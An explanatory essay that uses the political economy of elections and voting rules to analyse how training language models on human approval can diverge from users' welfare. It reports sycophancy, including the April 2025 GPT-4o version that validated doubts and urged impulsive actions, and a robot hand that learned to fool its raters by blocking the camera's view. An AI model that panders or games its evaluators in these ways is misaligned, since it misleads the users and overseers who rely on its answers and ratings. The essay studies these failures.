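# When an AI that maximizes approval stops serving the people who approve it

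## How can an AI that people approve of fail to serve them?

Developers build a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, in two broad stages. They first train it to predict the next word in an enormous quantity of text, then train it further, in large part on whether people approve of what it writes. Politicians also depend on approval, because voters can renew an official's term if they like what the official has done and end it if they don't. Political economists, who study how incentives shape what governments do, have spent decades working out when the pursuit of votes serves voters and when it harms them. Much of that work also applies to AI, because people who rate a chatbot, like people who vote, judge on what they know at the time, which may be incomplete or wrong.

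### How approval gets into a model

A model trained only to predict the next word makes a poor assistant. Lambert (2026) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. After only this first stage of training, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law and the weekday on which 2009 began. Tülu 3, a model that had gone through the later training, answered in two sentences.

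Part of that later training is preference training, which trains a model to produce answers that people rate higher. Its standard form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three steps. First, developers show the model examples of questions with good answers, so that it learns to respond to a question at all. Next, people pick between two answers to the same prompt, and a separate model, the reward model, learns from many such picks to predict which answer people will prefer. Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

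The usual reward model gives each answer a single number. If answer A scores a and answer B scores b, the predicted chance that a person picks A is

1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

If answers A and B have equal scores, people would be equally likely to pick either one. If A leads by one point, about 73% of people would pick it, and if it leads by three points, about 95% would. The formula doesn't account for whether either answer is true. Lambert points out that the chosen answer only has to be preferred to the other one shown, and both may be wrong.

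Developers train AI on people's preferences mostly because judging an answer is easier than writing one. Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. Most readers can say which of two such poems they prefer, even though nobody can write down a formula for a good one. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) say the method's great advantage is that people can convey a goal without having to specify it, although their survey, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is mainly about its problems.

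RLHF is now only part of this later training. For mathematics and code, developers increasingly reward answers that pass an automatic check rather than answers that people approve of. They also use AI models for some of the comparisons, though Lambert says the exact balance between human and AI judgments in the latest models is unknown. Human approval matters most where no answer key exists, as with tone, advice, comfort and many explanations.

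Once a model is in public use, its users supply approval too. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes testing each promising new version on a small number of users through A/B tests, which give different versions to different people. The company compares their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between answers shown side by side, and how they use the product. In April 2025, OpenAI also released a version of GPT‑4o that it had trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

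Meta published a more detailed account of training on live signals in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The team used the heart emoji that people can attach to a message from the Meta AI chatbot. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, but the team chose this signal partly because users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. They trained a reward model to predict hearts, then trained three versions of a Llama model that gave the heart score no weight, a moderate weight or a heavy weight. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the moderate version earned 9.7% more hearts than the no-weight version, and the heavy version earned 28% more.

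The main change was a more cheerful tone. But people often leave a heart as they sign off, and the heavily trained model learned that pattern. It began to say goodbye when nobody was leaving, and it said goodbye repeatedly to one user who kept typing gibberish.

Helpfulness scores also fell, by 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the heavy one. This is weaker evidence of harm than it looks, because the helpfulness score is itself a prediction of what paid annotators would prefer. The drop therefore shows one group of judges disagreeing with another. Han and colleagues also attribute part of it to a fixed amount of training effort, so effort that goes into earning hearts can't go into helpfulness. The goodbyes are stronger evidence, since it is hard to believe that anyone wanted them.

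### What approval and welfare mean

Approval is a favorable judgment (a rating, a choice between answers, continued use, a vote) that someone makes based on what they know at the time. The agent is the official or AI that acts, and the principal is the person the agent acts for. An approver is anyone whose approval trains or selects the agent. A voter is both an approver and a principal, while a paid rater is usually only an approver because the answers are meant for someone else.

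Welfare is how well an outcome serves people, measured by what they would want if they knew its consequences. The idea comes from *The Politician and the Judge* (Maskin and Tirole, 2004), which models elected and unelected officials. In the model, voters don't know which of two actions is better for them, and the optimal action is the one they would favor if they knew.

An AI serves people when it gives them what they would want if they knew all the consequences. Letting an expert decide what is good for them would count too much help as failure. For example, a climber who understands the risks of going up without oxygen may want a training plan, and a doctor may object. An AI that writes a good plan still serves the climber, who would want it even knowing every consequence. But if someone asks whether two medicines are safe together and is pleased to hear yes, that answer fails them if the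 medicines interact badly. An expert can establish whether the medicines interact, but the answer should be judged by the asker's own values.

A drawback of this definition is that nobody can observe welfare directly, so someone has to wait for the consequences or guess at them. Preferences also change with experience, as Lambert notes, so people who have lived through a decision may no longer want what they wanted when they made it. That hardly matters for questions about a drug interaction or a broken piece of code, but it matters a lot for advice about whether to leave a marriage.

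Pandering means choosing what approvers believe is best while knowing that something else would serve them better. Sycophancy is a related term. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, define it as a model's tendency to affirm a user's stated or implied view even when that view conflicts with the facts or with sound judgment. Some researchers also use the word for flattery and emotional validation where nobody has made a factual mistake, and Casper and colleagues use "pandering" and "sycophancy" for much the same thing.

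The words are worth keeping apart because pandering requires knowledge. A model that gives a wrong answer because it has no better one isn't pandering. Shapira and colleagues similarly exclude errors that a model would make even without a hint of what the user thinks. A model that answers correctly when the question is neutral, but wrongly when the user favors a wrong answer, is about as close as an AI comes to the politician who knows better.

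### The comparison with elections

| | Election | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Approver | Voter | Paid rater or user |
| Incumbent | Official in office | The model, or the developer that releases it |
| Vote | Ballot | Rating, choice between answers, continued use |
| Reward for winning | Another term | The behavior becomes more common, or the version stays in service |

The comparison with elected politicians is imperfect, because a model has no career to protect and a user can rate a hundred answers between two elections. But the incentive is similar, because whatever wins approval survives in both cases.

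A developer, like a model, can put approval ahead of users' interests. Before OpenAI released the April 2025 version of GPT‑4o, some of its expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but users in the A/B test liked it. The Decoder reported that people who had this version came back more often, and that the team responsible for the model's tone had warned that it was too sycophantic. OpenAI chose the users' approval over the professional objections and finished the rollout on April 25. It began to reverse the rollout on April 28, having concluded that the model was validating doubts, fueling anger and urging impulsive actions.

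### One hundred questions

Suppose people ask an AI 100 questions. Each question has a popular answer, the one most people already believe, and it is right in 70 cases. The AI always knows the right answer. People approve whenever they hear the popular answer and disapprove otherwise.

If the popular answer is correct for 70 out of 100 questions, an AI that panders by always giving the popular answer will win approval every time but be wrong about 30 of them. A truthful AI that answers every question correctly will win approval only 70 times. Any process that selects for approval will therefore pick the pandering AI by a wide margin.

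Nobody in this example is careless or malicious. The approvers report their honest opinions, and a reward model could learn those opinions perfectly without closing the gap between what people approve of and what serves them. Hiring more raters wouldn't help if the new ones believed the same things. The two AIs behave identically on 70 of the questions, so those ratings don't distinguish them, and on the other 30 every rating favors the AI that serves people less well.

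People who ask the panderer get 70 right answers, the same number they would have gotten on their own, so they gain nothing from its greater knowledge. Maskin and Tirole make the same complaint about elected officials. Voters delegate decisions to representatives partly because representatives know more, and an official who just does what is popular wastes that knowledge.

The harm from pandering depends on how often the popular answer is right. An AI that always gives the popular answer will be wrong on five questions in 100 if that answer is right 95% of the time, and on 45 if it is right 55% of the time. Maskin and Tirole expect the popular answer to be right often on familiar questions but seldom on technical ones, so pandering does the most damage where people have the most reason to consult someone who knows better.

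The result also depends on when people find out the right answers. If they learned every answer before giving their verdict, the truthful AI would win approval 100 times and the panderer 70. If they only sometimes find out, formal models of pandering can be used to calculate how often they must do so for truthfulness to win more approval. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2011) paraphrased one such model's advice to an officeholder as "When in doubt, do the popular thing," which applies when the public is unlikely to learn whether a choice was correct.

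### Why approval is a good guide until it isn't

Approval usually agrees with welfare, which is why people use it as a guide. Even in the example, the two coincide 70 times out of 100. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and Han and colleagues found that hearts and helpfulness generally rose together. For the goldfish poem there may be no gap, because a poem the reader likes better is, for most purposes, the better poem. Elections are useful for a similar reason. In Maskin and Tirole's account, they push officials with their own agendas to act in the public interest and let voters remove the ones who don't.

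Even if approval matches welfare on average, the match can fail when a model is optimized heavily for approval. Lambert writes that when RLHF is taken too far, the reward model's score typically keeps climbing while actual quality peaks and then declines. Developers limit the damage by penalizing the model for moving far from its starting point, but this doesn't change what the score measures. Approval and welfare can diverge for three reasons.

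**People want different things.** Lambert gives two replies to someone panicking about a presentation tomorrow, one blunt (practice, sleep, stop overthinking it) and one warm. Some people would be better off with the blunt reply and know it. But if most raters prefer warmth, a model trained on their pooled choices will be warm to everyone, even if every rater is perfectly well informed. Spatial voting theory covers the political version of this problem. It treats policies as points on a line and is used to predict where vote-seeking candidates will stand.

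**People know less than the agent.** The 100 questions are a pure case of this. Casper and colleagues describe a physical one, in which researchers used human feedback to train a robotic hand to grasp an object. The people judging it saw only a flat image, and the hand learned to place itself between the viewer and the object, which they couldn't tell apart from a real grasp. Training on approval was enough to produce this behavior, and the robot didn't need to understand that it was fooling anyone.

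**The harm comes after the rating.** A user gives a thumbs-up seconds after reading that their business plan is brilliant, and runs out of savings a year later. This user also lacks knowledge when rating the answer but eventually finds out it was wrong, whereas someone who gets bad legal advice may never learn that it was bad. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published in the week of the rollback, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. Governments face the same temptation to raise spending or cut taxes before an election and leave the bill until afterward, a pattern economists call the political budget cycle.

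## Where does approval-seeking lead when people want different things?

One policy often has to serve people who want different things. Suppose seven people share an AI that answers questions about investments, and the developer must choose how many sentences about risk every answer will include. Four people want none and three want ten. All seven know what they want and why, so more information wouldn't bring them closer to agreement.

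Spatial voting theory represents the possible settings as points on a line, from no sentences on risk to many. In politics, the line might run from left to right or from low spending to high. Each person has an ideal point, the policy they like best.

The theory also needs an assumption about how people rank the other policies on the line. The usual one is that preferences are single-peaked, meaning that a person prefers whichever of two policies on the same side of their ideal point is closer to it (Miller 2014, *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting*). Someone who wants four sentences on risk prefers five to six, and three to two. They could prefer either three or six, because those lie on opposite sides of four.

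Single-peaked preferences are plausible for most matters of degree, such as how long or how cautious an answer should be. But some preferences have more than one peak. A person might want either a full list of risks or no list at all, and like half a list least because it is misleading.

### Why the middle wins

The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting has a definite winner when policies lie on a line and an odd number of people have single-peaked preferences. If the people are ordered by ideal point, the winner is the middle person's ideal point, m. In a vote between m and any policy y to its right, everyone whose ideal point is at m or to its left prefers m, because going from m to y moves the policy further from their ideal point. Those people make up more than half of the group, so m wins. By the same argument, m also beats any policy to its left.

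This is the median voter theorem. Its proof uses only the order of people along the line, so it would still hold if the people at either end moved much further out.

Black was thinking of committees voting on motions, but his result also applies to two candidates who want to win, even if neither cares about the median voter. If one candidate stands anywhere other than m, the other can win by standing at m. If one stands at m, the other can do no better than tie, by standing there too. Duggan (2004), in *Candidate Objectives and Electoral Equilibrium*, proves that the only stable pair of positions is both candidates at m.

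In *Stability in Competition*, Hotelling (1929) had already found a similar pull toward the middle among shops. In a version of his model without prices, two shops sell the same thing on a mile-long street with customers spread evenly along it. The public would do best with one shop a quarter of a mile from each end. Nobody would then walk more than a quarter of a mile, and the average walk would be an eighth of a mile. But each shop gains customers by moving toward its rival, so both end up near the center. People at the ends of the street then walk half a mile, and the average walk doubles to a quarter of a mile. Hotelling saw the same convergence in the platforms of the Republican and Democratic parties, and in cider, shoes and Protestant churches.

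Two competing shops both stay open, so placing them side by side is wasteful, but an election puts only one policy into effect. A single AI with one setting for everyone is like the election, and a setting in the middle of what users want may be reasonable. Several developers competing for the same users are more like the shops, and could end up offering chatbots that are too alike.

Downs (1957), in *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy*, applied Hotelling's idea to parties that adopt policies strictly to gain votes. On this view, any good that a party's policies do is a by-product, like the coal a miner supplies to other people by working for wages. The description fits a model trained on approval at least as well as a politician.

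Downs also worked out when parties would stay apart. On a scale of voters' views from 0 to 100, with one party at 25 and the other at 75, both parties move inward if most voters are near 50. But if voters cluster near the two ends and stay home when their party drifts too far from them, a party that moves inward loses more votes at its own end than it gains in the middle. Grofman (2004), in *Downs and Two Party Convergence*, concludes from later work that two parties face pressure to converge but generally shouldn't be expected to do so fully. Users can also leave, by closing the app, so we should expect an approval-seeking AI to be pulled toward the median user's preference but not necessarily to reach it.

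### What the median leaves out

In the seven-person example, the median ideal point is 0, so an AI that writes nothing about risk beats any alternative by at least four votes to three.

How well this serves the seven people depends on how much it hurts to miss a person's ideal. Suppose the loss grows with the square of the distance, so that missing by ten is 100 times as bad as missing by one. At 0, the four people lose nothing and the three lose 100 each, for a total of 300. At the mean of the seven ideal points, which is 30/7 or about 4.29, the four lose about 18 each and the three lose about 33 each, for a total of about 171. If the loss instead grows in proportion to distance, the total is lower at 0 than at the mean.

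| Sentences on risk | Total loss, squared distance | Total loss, plain distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the median) | 300 | 30 |
| 4.29 (the mean) | 171 | 34.3 |

The mean always gives the smallest total of squared distances, and the median the smallest total of plain distances. In this case, moving the policy up from 0 raises the total distance because each step brings it one step closer to three people and one step further from four.

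Squared loss seems more accurate when small misses hardly matter and large ones are serious. One unwanted sentence about risk takes a reader a few seconds, while someone who wanted ten such sentences and got none may make a decision they would otherwise have avoided. For other matters, such as how much of a shared budget to spend, plain distance may be the better measure.

But the votes are the same in both cases, because four people prefer 0 to 4.29 and three prefer 4.29 to 0 however fast their losses grow. Counting votes doesn't measure how much each person minds, so a majority that barely minds can outvote a minority that minds a great deal. If the three people wanted 100 sentences instead of ten, 0 would still win, but the total squared loss there would rise from 300 to 30,000.

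According to Downs, this equality holds in a world of perfect information, where a government gives every citizen's preferences the same weight. When information is imperfect, people who care intensely about one policy are more likely to base their whole vote on it, so parties give them more attention. But parties also give more attention to people with the money to persuade others, and money is a poor measure of how much anyone stands to lose.

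### When people are mistaken about what they want

So far, the seven people have wanted what serves them. Suppose instead that they all underestimate how much they need to know about risk, and each would want two more sentences if they knew the consequences. Then two sentences would best serve the four who ask for none, and twelve would best serve the three who ask for ten.

People still vote for what they think they want, so the winner is still 0. Four people now miss their true ideal by 2 and three miss it by 12, for a total squared loss of 448. If all seven had voted for their true ideals, the median would have been 2 and the total loss 300. The mistake adds so much loss because it moves the policy further from the three people whom the compromise already served worst.

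An AI can often give each person a policy of their own, which a government can't do. If everyone gets the number of sentences they ask for, nobody has to compromise. Each person still misses their true ideal by 2, so the total loss is 7 × 4 = 28. This is much lower than 448, which is a good argument for personalized AI. But the remaining 28 comes from the requests themselves, so following them more faithfully can't reduce it.

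Asking more people helps with some mistakes and not with others. What a person thinks they want can be written as

perceived ideal = true ideal + shared error + individual error,

where the shared error is the same for everyone, and the individual errors are independent of one another and average out to zero. If individual errors are typically about 3 points, the average of nine people's errors is typically about 1 point, and the average of 900 people's is about 0.1. The shared error is the same size whether nine people answer or 900. (A median also improves with numbers if true ideals lie symmetrically around the middle, but in a lopsided group like this one, individual errors can shift it.)

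The best-known result of this kind is the jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, an 18th-century French mathematician. If each of 101 people has a 60% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If they all read the same misleading article and are either all right or all wrong, the majority will be right only 60% of the time, the same as any one person.

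McMurray (2022), in *Polarization and pandering in common-interest elections*, applies Condorcet's idea to policies that lie along a line. All the voters in the model want the policy closest to some unknown best point, but each has different private evidence about where that point is. If two candidates take different positions and the voters' evidence is independent, the candidate closer to the best point almost surely wins in a large electorate.

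But the voters' evidence is useful only if they have a real choice. Suppose the best point is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1. If both candidates stand at 0, the average squared loss is 1/3. If they stand at −0.5 and 0.5, and a large electorate picks the closer one, it falls to 1/12. Candidates who care enough about winning will still crowd into the center, which McMurray calls a spatial form of pandering to voters' premature opinions. The temptation is fairly weak in McMurray's model, because a good platform wins a large election even if it is far from the center, and candidates stay well apart even when they want very badly to win. All of this depends on voters having independent evidence, because a shared error would lead the whole electorate to the wrong candidate.

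Downs gives a reason to expect voters' errors to last. One vote almost never decides an election, so a voter who spends a weekend studying policy gets practically nothing in return. Someone who asks an AI about their own savings has a much better reason to check the answer. A paid rater who compares two answers to someone else's question is more like the voter.

Personalization also has a drawback that the first version of the example doesn't show. Suppose all seven people need five sentences on risk, but they ask for 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8. A single policy at the median would give all of them what they need. Giving each person what they ask for would produce a total squared loss of 9 + 4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4 + 9 = 28. The total is the same as before, but here it comes from individual errors that pooling would have canceled. So personalization suits matters of taste, where people have good reasons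 to want different things, while pooling suits questions that have one answer for everybody, such as whether two medicines interact, as long as people's mistakes about them are independent.

### More than one question at once

Most policies differ in several respects. Answers about investments, for example, can differ in length, tone and the number of sentences on risk. Majority voting has a definite winner when the options differ in only one respect, but almost never when they differ in two or more.

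In 1967 the political economist Charles Plott worked out the conditions under which a policy is unbeatable. In Miller's version, an odd number of voters have different ideal points on a plane, and each prefers whichever policy is closer to their own. A policy is unbeatable only if it is one voter's ideal point and the other voters pair off on exactly opposite sides of it. If one person changes their mind slightly, there may no longer be an unbeatable policy. A large electorate doesn't solve the problem by itself. *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions* (McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar, 1980) extends Plott's condition to a continuous spread of voters, where it is just as demanding because every group pulling in some range of directions needs an equally large group pulling in the opposite range.

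When no option beats every other in a head-to-head vote, majorities can go in circles, preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, concluded that someone who knows everyone's preferences and decides which proposals come to a vote, and in what order, could lead a group from almost any starting point to almost any other through a series of majority votes. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, proved this under much weaker assumptions about what voters want, and noted that the final policy could leave everyone worse off than some alternative would.

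In a small example, Ana, Ben and Cleo have $100 to divide, and each votes for whichever proposal gives them more.

| | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Who prefers it to the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $34 | $33 | $33 | |
| First proposal | $35 | $34 | $0 | Ana and Ben |
| Second proposal | $0 | $35 | $1 | Ben and Cleo |
| Third proposal | $1 | $0 | $2 | Ana and Cleo |

Every proposal wins by two votes to one. By the end, $97 is gone and all three people are much worse off.

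This works only because Ana, Ben and Cleo look at one pair of options at a time and never ask where the votes are heading. Miller gives another reason to think "anything can happen" is an exaggeration. Call a line across the plane a median line if no more than half the ideal points lie on either side of it. If all the median lines met at a single point, that point would win. Usually they nearly meet, and the smallest circle that touches all of them is called the yolk. A policy always loses to any policy closer to the yolk's center by more than twice the yolk's radius, so each vote can move the outcome outward by at most that much. If the yolk is small, an agenda-setter who wants an extreme result needs a long series of proposals with large jumps back and forth, which even inattentive voters might notice. *Limits on Agenda Control*, by Feld, Grofman and Miller, concludes that plausible agendas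 will probably produce outcomes near the center.

Requiring more than a bare majority also helps. *Aggregation and Social Choice* (Caplin and Nalebuff, 1991) gives conditions under which no alternative can beat the mean voter's ideal policy if a change needs 64% of the vote. In the seven-person example, this rule would protect the minority, because a move from 4.29 sentences to 0 has the support of only four people, or 57%, and would fail.

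Developers who train an AI on ratings set an agenda too, because they choose which answers people compare. How much power this gives them depends on which voting rule the training resembles.

### When stronger feelings win more votes

In the models above, someone who slightly prefers one candidate is just as certain to vote for that candidate as someone whom the other would ruin. Probabilistic voting models change this. Lindbeck and Weibull (1987), in *Balanced-budget redistribution as the outcome of political competition*, have two parties compete by promising transfers of money to different groups. Voters also like or dislike the parties for other reasons, which the parties can't observe exactly. A party therefore can't be sure of anyone's vote, but it can improve its chances with a person by offering them more. If party A offers policy x and party B offers y, the chance that person i votes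 for A is

F(uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y)),

where uᵢ is how much person i values a policy, and F rises from 0 to 1 as A's offer gets better by comparison. F can differ from one person to another. In one version of the model it is the same S-shaped curve that a reward model uses to predict which of two answers people will prefer.

The strength of people's preferences can affect who wins when votes are a matter of probability. In the earlier example of seven people with squared losses, before anyone was mistaken, suppose each person starts with a 50% chance of voting for either candidate, and each point of difference in loss adds half a percentage point to the chance of voting for the better one. One candidate offers 4.29 sentences on risk and the other offers 0. Each of the four people who want 0 still has a 40.8% chance of voting for 4.29, because it is only slightly worse for them. Each of the three who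 want ten has an 83.7% chance. The candidate offering 4.29 can therefore expect 4.14 of the seven votes, even though a majority prefers 0. With these numbers, the candidate whose policy has the smaller total loss can expect more votes, so both will move to 4.29, the mean of what the seven people want.

Lindbeck and Weibull prove a more general version. If an equilibrium exists, both parties make the same promises, and those promises maximize

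w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ,

where the weight wᵢ is how much a slightly better offer raises the chance of winning person i's vote when the two parties' offers are equal. If everyone has the same weight, selfish parties chasing selfish voters produce the same distribution of income as a government that sets out to maximize total happiness. This also works in many dimensions, where the median voter theorem fails.

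The weights usually aren't equal, however. A loyal supporter will vote for the same party almost regardless of what it offers, so neither party gains much by pleasing that person. If the three people who want ten sentences respond to offers only a quarter as strongly as the other four, the vote-seeking policy falls from 4.29 to 1.58. If the four are the less responsive ones instead, it rises to 7.5. Lindbeck and Weibull give an example in which poor voters lean toward one party and rich voters toward the other. Both parties offer middle-income voters so much that those voters end up with the highest net incomes. By the same logic, an AI company that trains on whatever keeps people using its product will give the most weight to users who might leave, and little to those who depend on it most.

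The equilibrium also requires enough uncertainty about how people will vote. If parties could predict every vote from their promises alone, either one could take a little money from one person, share it among everyone else and win nearly all the votes, and the other could then do the same. But when voting is uncertain, the $97 disaster doesn't happen. *Pareto optimality of policy proposals with probabilistic voting* (Coughlin, 1982) proves that a candidate responding to a rival will always propose something Pareto optimal, meaning no alternative would make one person better off without making another worse off.

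The version of the model in *Electoral outcomes with probabilistic voting and Nash social welfare maxima* leads to a policy that maximizes a Nash-type welfare function instead of a plain sum of utilities. This function multiplies people's utilities together, so it gives more protection to anyone who would be left with very little.

Which theory applies depends on whether people become more likely to approve as they gain more. The median result is less robust. *Political Equilibrium in Representative Democracy* (1989) shows that if voters care even slightly about which candidate wins, regardless of policy, no policy near the median is an equilibrium. Pure majority voting is therefore a special case, and its failure to account for how strongly people feel may be less of a problem in practice than the seven-person example suggests.

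Probabilistic voting does not correct mistaken beliefs, because people vote on what they expect a policy to do for them. If all seven people again ask for two sentences too few, both candidates will offer 4.29 sentences when 6.29 would be best. The total squared loss will be 199 instead of 171, and the difference of 28 equals the loss that remained with personalization.

### When approval-seeking is good for people

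Together, these results imply that an agent seeking majority approval will tend toward the median when one policy has to serve everyone, the options differ in only one respect and preferences are single-peaked. The median is the best choice if people's losses grow in proportion to the distance between the policy and the one they prefer. If people instead become more likely to approve the more they gain, and this relationship is the same for everyone, the agent will maximize total utility even when the options differ in many ways. If the agent can treat each person separately, it doesn't need to compromise.

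In each case, the approvers have to be the people affected, or at least want what those people want. What the median rater wants can be far from what the median user wants. Voters who compare options two at a time also need some protection from whoever chooses the pairs.

People also have to be right about what serves them, or their errors have to cancel out when the agent pools their judgments. For an AI with many users, this is probably the hardest condition to check, because when the other conditions fail, somebody is dissatisfied. Three people who want ten sentences on risk and get none will complain or go elsewhere. But if all seven ask for two fewer sentences than they need and get what they asked for, they will all give the answer a thumbs-up.

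## What kind of election is training on human ratings?

A reward model has to combine many people's comparisons into one score for each answer, so developers who train on ratings are using a voting rule, though they rarely set out to choose one. The model predicts which of two answers a person will choose from the gap between the answers' scores, using the formula given earlier, which statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model. Developers fit it by finding the scores that make the recorded choices most likely.

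If everyone wanted the same thing and sometimes picked the wrong answer by accident, the fitted scores would measure what they all wanted. When people disagree, the scores also determine whose preferences win. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that, at the best fit, each answer's average predicted win rate equals its actual average win rate. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores rank answers by how often they beat a randomly drawn rival. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model flexible enough to give any answer any score.

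Jean-Charles de Borda, an 18th-century French mathematician, proposed the same ranking for elections. In a Borda count, each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate gets one point for every rival that a voter ranks lower.

### How an unbeaten answer can lose

Of the seven people who share an AI for investment questions, four want no sentences about risk and three want 10. Suppose the developer asks them to compare answers with 0, 10 and 20 such sentences. The four prefer fewer sentences. For the three, 0 and 20 are equally far from their ideal of 10, but they lean toward 20 because they can skip what they don't need.

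| Sentences on risk | Head-to-head votes | Borda points | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Beats 10 and 20, both by 4 to 3 | 8 | 0 |
| 10 | Loses to 0, beats 20 by 7 to 0 | 10 | 0.43 |
| 20 | Loses to both | 3 | −1.10 |

The median, 0, is the Condorcet winner, meaning it wins every head-to-head vote, but the Borda count and the reward model both pick 10. The fitted scores imply that 61% of people would choose ten sentences over none, but only 43% do. No set of three scores can match all three votes, and the best overall fit ranks 10 above 0 because 10 beats 20 by such a large margin.

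*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) shows the same reversal in a real language model, Google's small Gemma 2 2B. The researchers simulated a population in which three-fifths of people ranked blue first, red second and green last, while the rest ranked red first, green second and blue last. After RLHF on 2,048 comparisons from this population, the model named red as its favorite color almost every time. When the researchers left green out, it named blue.

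They regard this as a failure, because a majority wanted blue. The outcome is less clearly bad for people, because rankings, like votes, don't show how much anyone minds. With squared losses, the seven people lose 300 in total with no sentences and 400 with ten. If the three minded every miss twice as much, the total loss with none would rise to 600, but everyone's ranking would stay the same. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favoring widely acceptable answers over those with narrower, stronger support, which can protect a minority but can also favor blandness.

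### What the developer controls

How often the developer includes the 20-sentence answer affects which answer wins, even though nobody likes it best. Comparisons with it help 10 more than 0, because everyone prefers 10 to 20 but only four people prefer 0 to 20. If the developer includes it less than a third as often as each of the others, 0 gets the highest score instead, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

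This can also happen by accident. Language models often produce many rewordings of the same answer, and each counts as another rival. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many near-duplicates, though someone still has to decide how similar two answers must be to count as duplicates.

Even a data-cleaning step can change the voting rule. Developers often collect several people's judgments of a pair of answers and keep only the majority's choice. If they do this before fitting the reward model, the scores rank answers by how many others they beat in head-to-head majority votes, which political scientists call the Copeland rule. In the example, 0 would then beat 10.

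A single score per answer does have one advantage over a series of majority votes, because scores can't form a cycle. When Ana, Ben and Cleo voted on one pair of proposals at a time, they ended up with $3 out of $100. If they instead compared all four divisions of the money, the near-equal split they started with would get 6 Borda points and the $3 outcome would get 3, the lowest total.

Real reward models are less flexible than the proof assumes, because the same internal settings produce every score. Halpern and colleagues review a proof that a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of an answer's features can rank two answers in the wrong order even if every rater agrees which is better. This can happen when fitting other comparisons better outweighs getting the unanimous one right.

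### How much welfare does this lose?

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the loss as distortion, the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility a model could have given its users to the average utility the trained model gives them. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and a distortion of 3 means that, in the worst case, users could have been three times as well off.

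They assume that each user values each answer somewhere between 0 and 1, and picks x over y with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y)))),

where u is that user's own utility. The parameter β measures how closely choices follow utility. If β is 5, a user picks the better answer 99% of the time when the gap in utility is 1, and 62% of the time when it is 0.1.

Some loss is unavoidable, because a choice can't be more than 100% certain, however strongly a person feels. Suppose β is 5, and about a fifth of users value one answer at 1 and every other answer at 0. The rest value that answer at 0 and all the others at 0.1. Every comparison then comes out about even, so the data don't reveal which answer is special. But it is worth about 0.20 to the average user, and the others are worth about 0.08. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user makes only one comparison and there are many possible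 answers, no training method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is about 2.5 when β is 5. If nothing limits how far training can move the model, RLHF's distortion is at most the square of this number, or about 6.4.

In practice, developers penalize the model for moving far from its starting point, and RLHF can then do much worse. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion can grow exponentially with β. In a version of their example, there are three possible answers and β is 10. Nearly everyone values C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0, but three people in 10,000 value B at 1 and both A and C at 0. The starting model almost never writes C, and the penalty keeps it from learning to, so training can only shift the model between A and B.

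Suppose about 73% of people would pick A over B, but C appears in the comparisons 10,000 times as often as either of them, so the scores of A and B depend mostly on how they do against C. Most people almost always choose C over both, picking A about once in 8,000 tries and B about once in 22,000. That difference is so small that the three people in 10,000 who love B are enough to put B ahead. RLHF therefore steers the model toward B, although A is worth over 300 times as much to the average user.

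In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues reach a much more favorable conclusion. They study RLHF with reward clipping, which caps extreme scores, and trace the exponential loss to a mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the starting model writes. In the case they treat as representative, distortion grows roughly in proportion to β × B, where B is a limit on the logarithm of that mismatch. With no mismatch, distortion is proportional to β, which is the best any method can do apart from a constant factor. Their plain-language summary describes the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

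These results are compatible. Gölz and colleagues acknowledge that their exponential example depends on a mismatch, and they don't resolve the matched case. The remaining disagreement is about which case is typical. The mismatch should be small when a developer collects ratings of its own model's latest answers, but it could be large when the developer reuses ratings of other models' answers. The exponential result is therefore best read as a warning about old or borrowed data.

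Public leaderboards can have a similar problem. Chatbot Arena ranks models by users' choices between two anonymous answers, and Gölz and colleagues point out that it fits the same formula. It also shows new and highly ranked models more often, so its ranking depends partly on which models it compares.

### Other voting rules

Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced Nash learning from human feedback. Developers train a model to predict, for any two answers, what share of people would prefer each, instead of giving each answer a single score. They then train the language model against a rival model, aiming for answers that people prefer at least half the time, whatever the rival produces.

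The ideal result is a maximal lottery, a mix of answers that no other mix would beat on average. It chooses the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. Gölz and colleagues prove that this method achieves the lowest possible worst-case distortion, even when the comparisons don't match the starting model.

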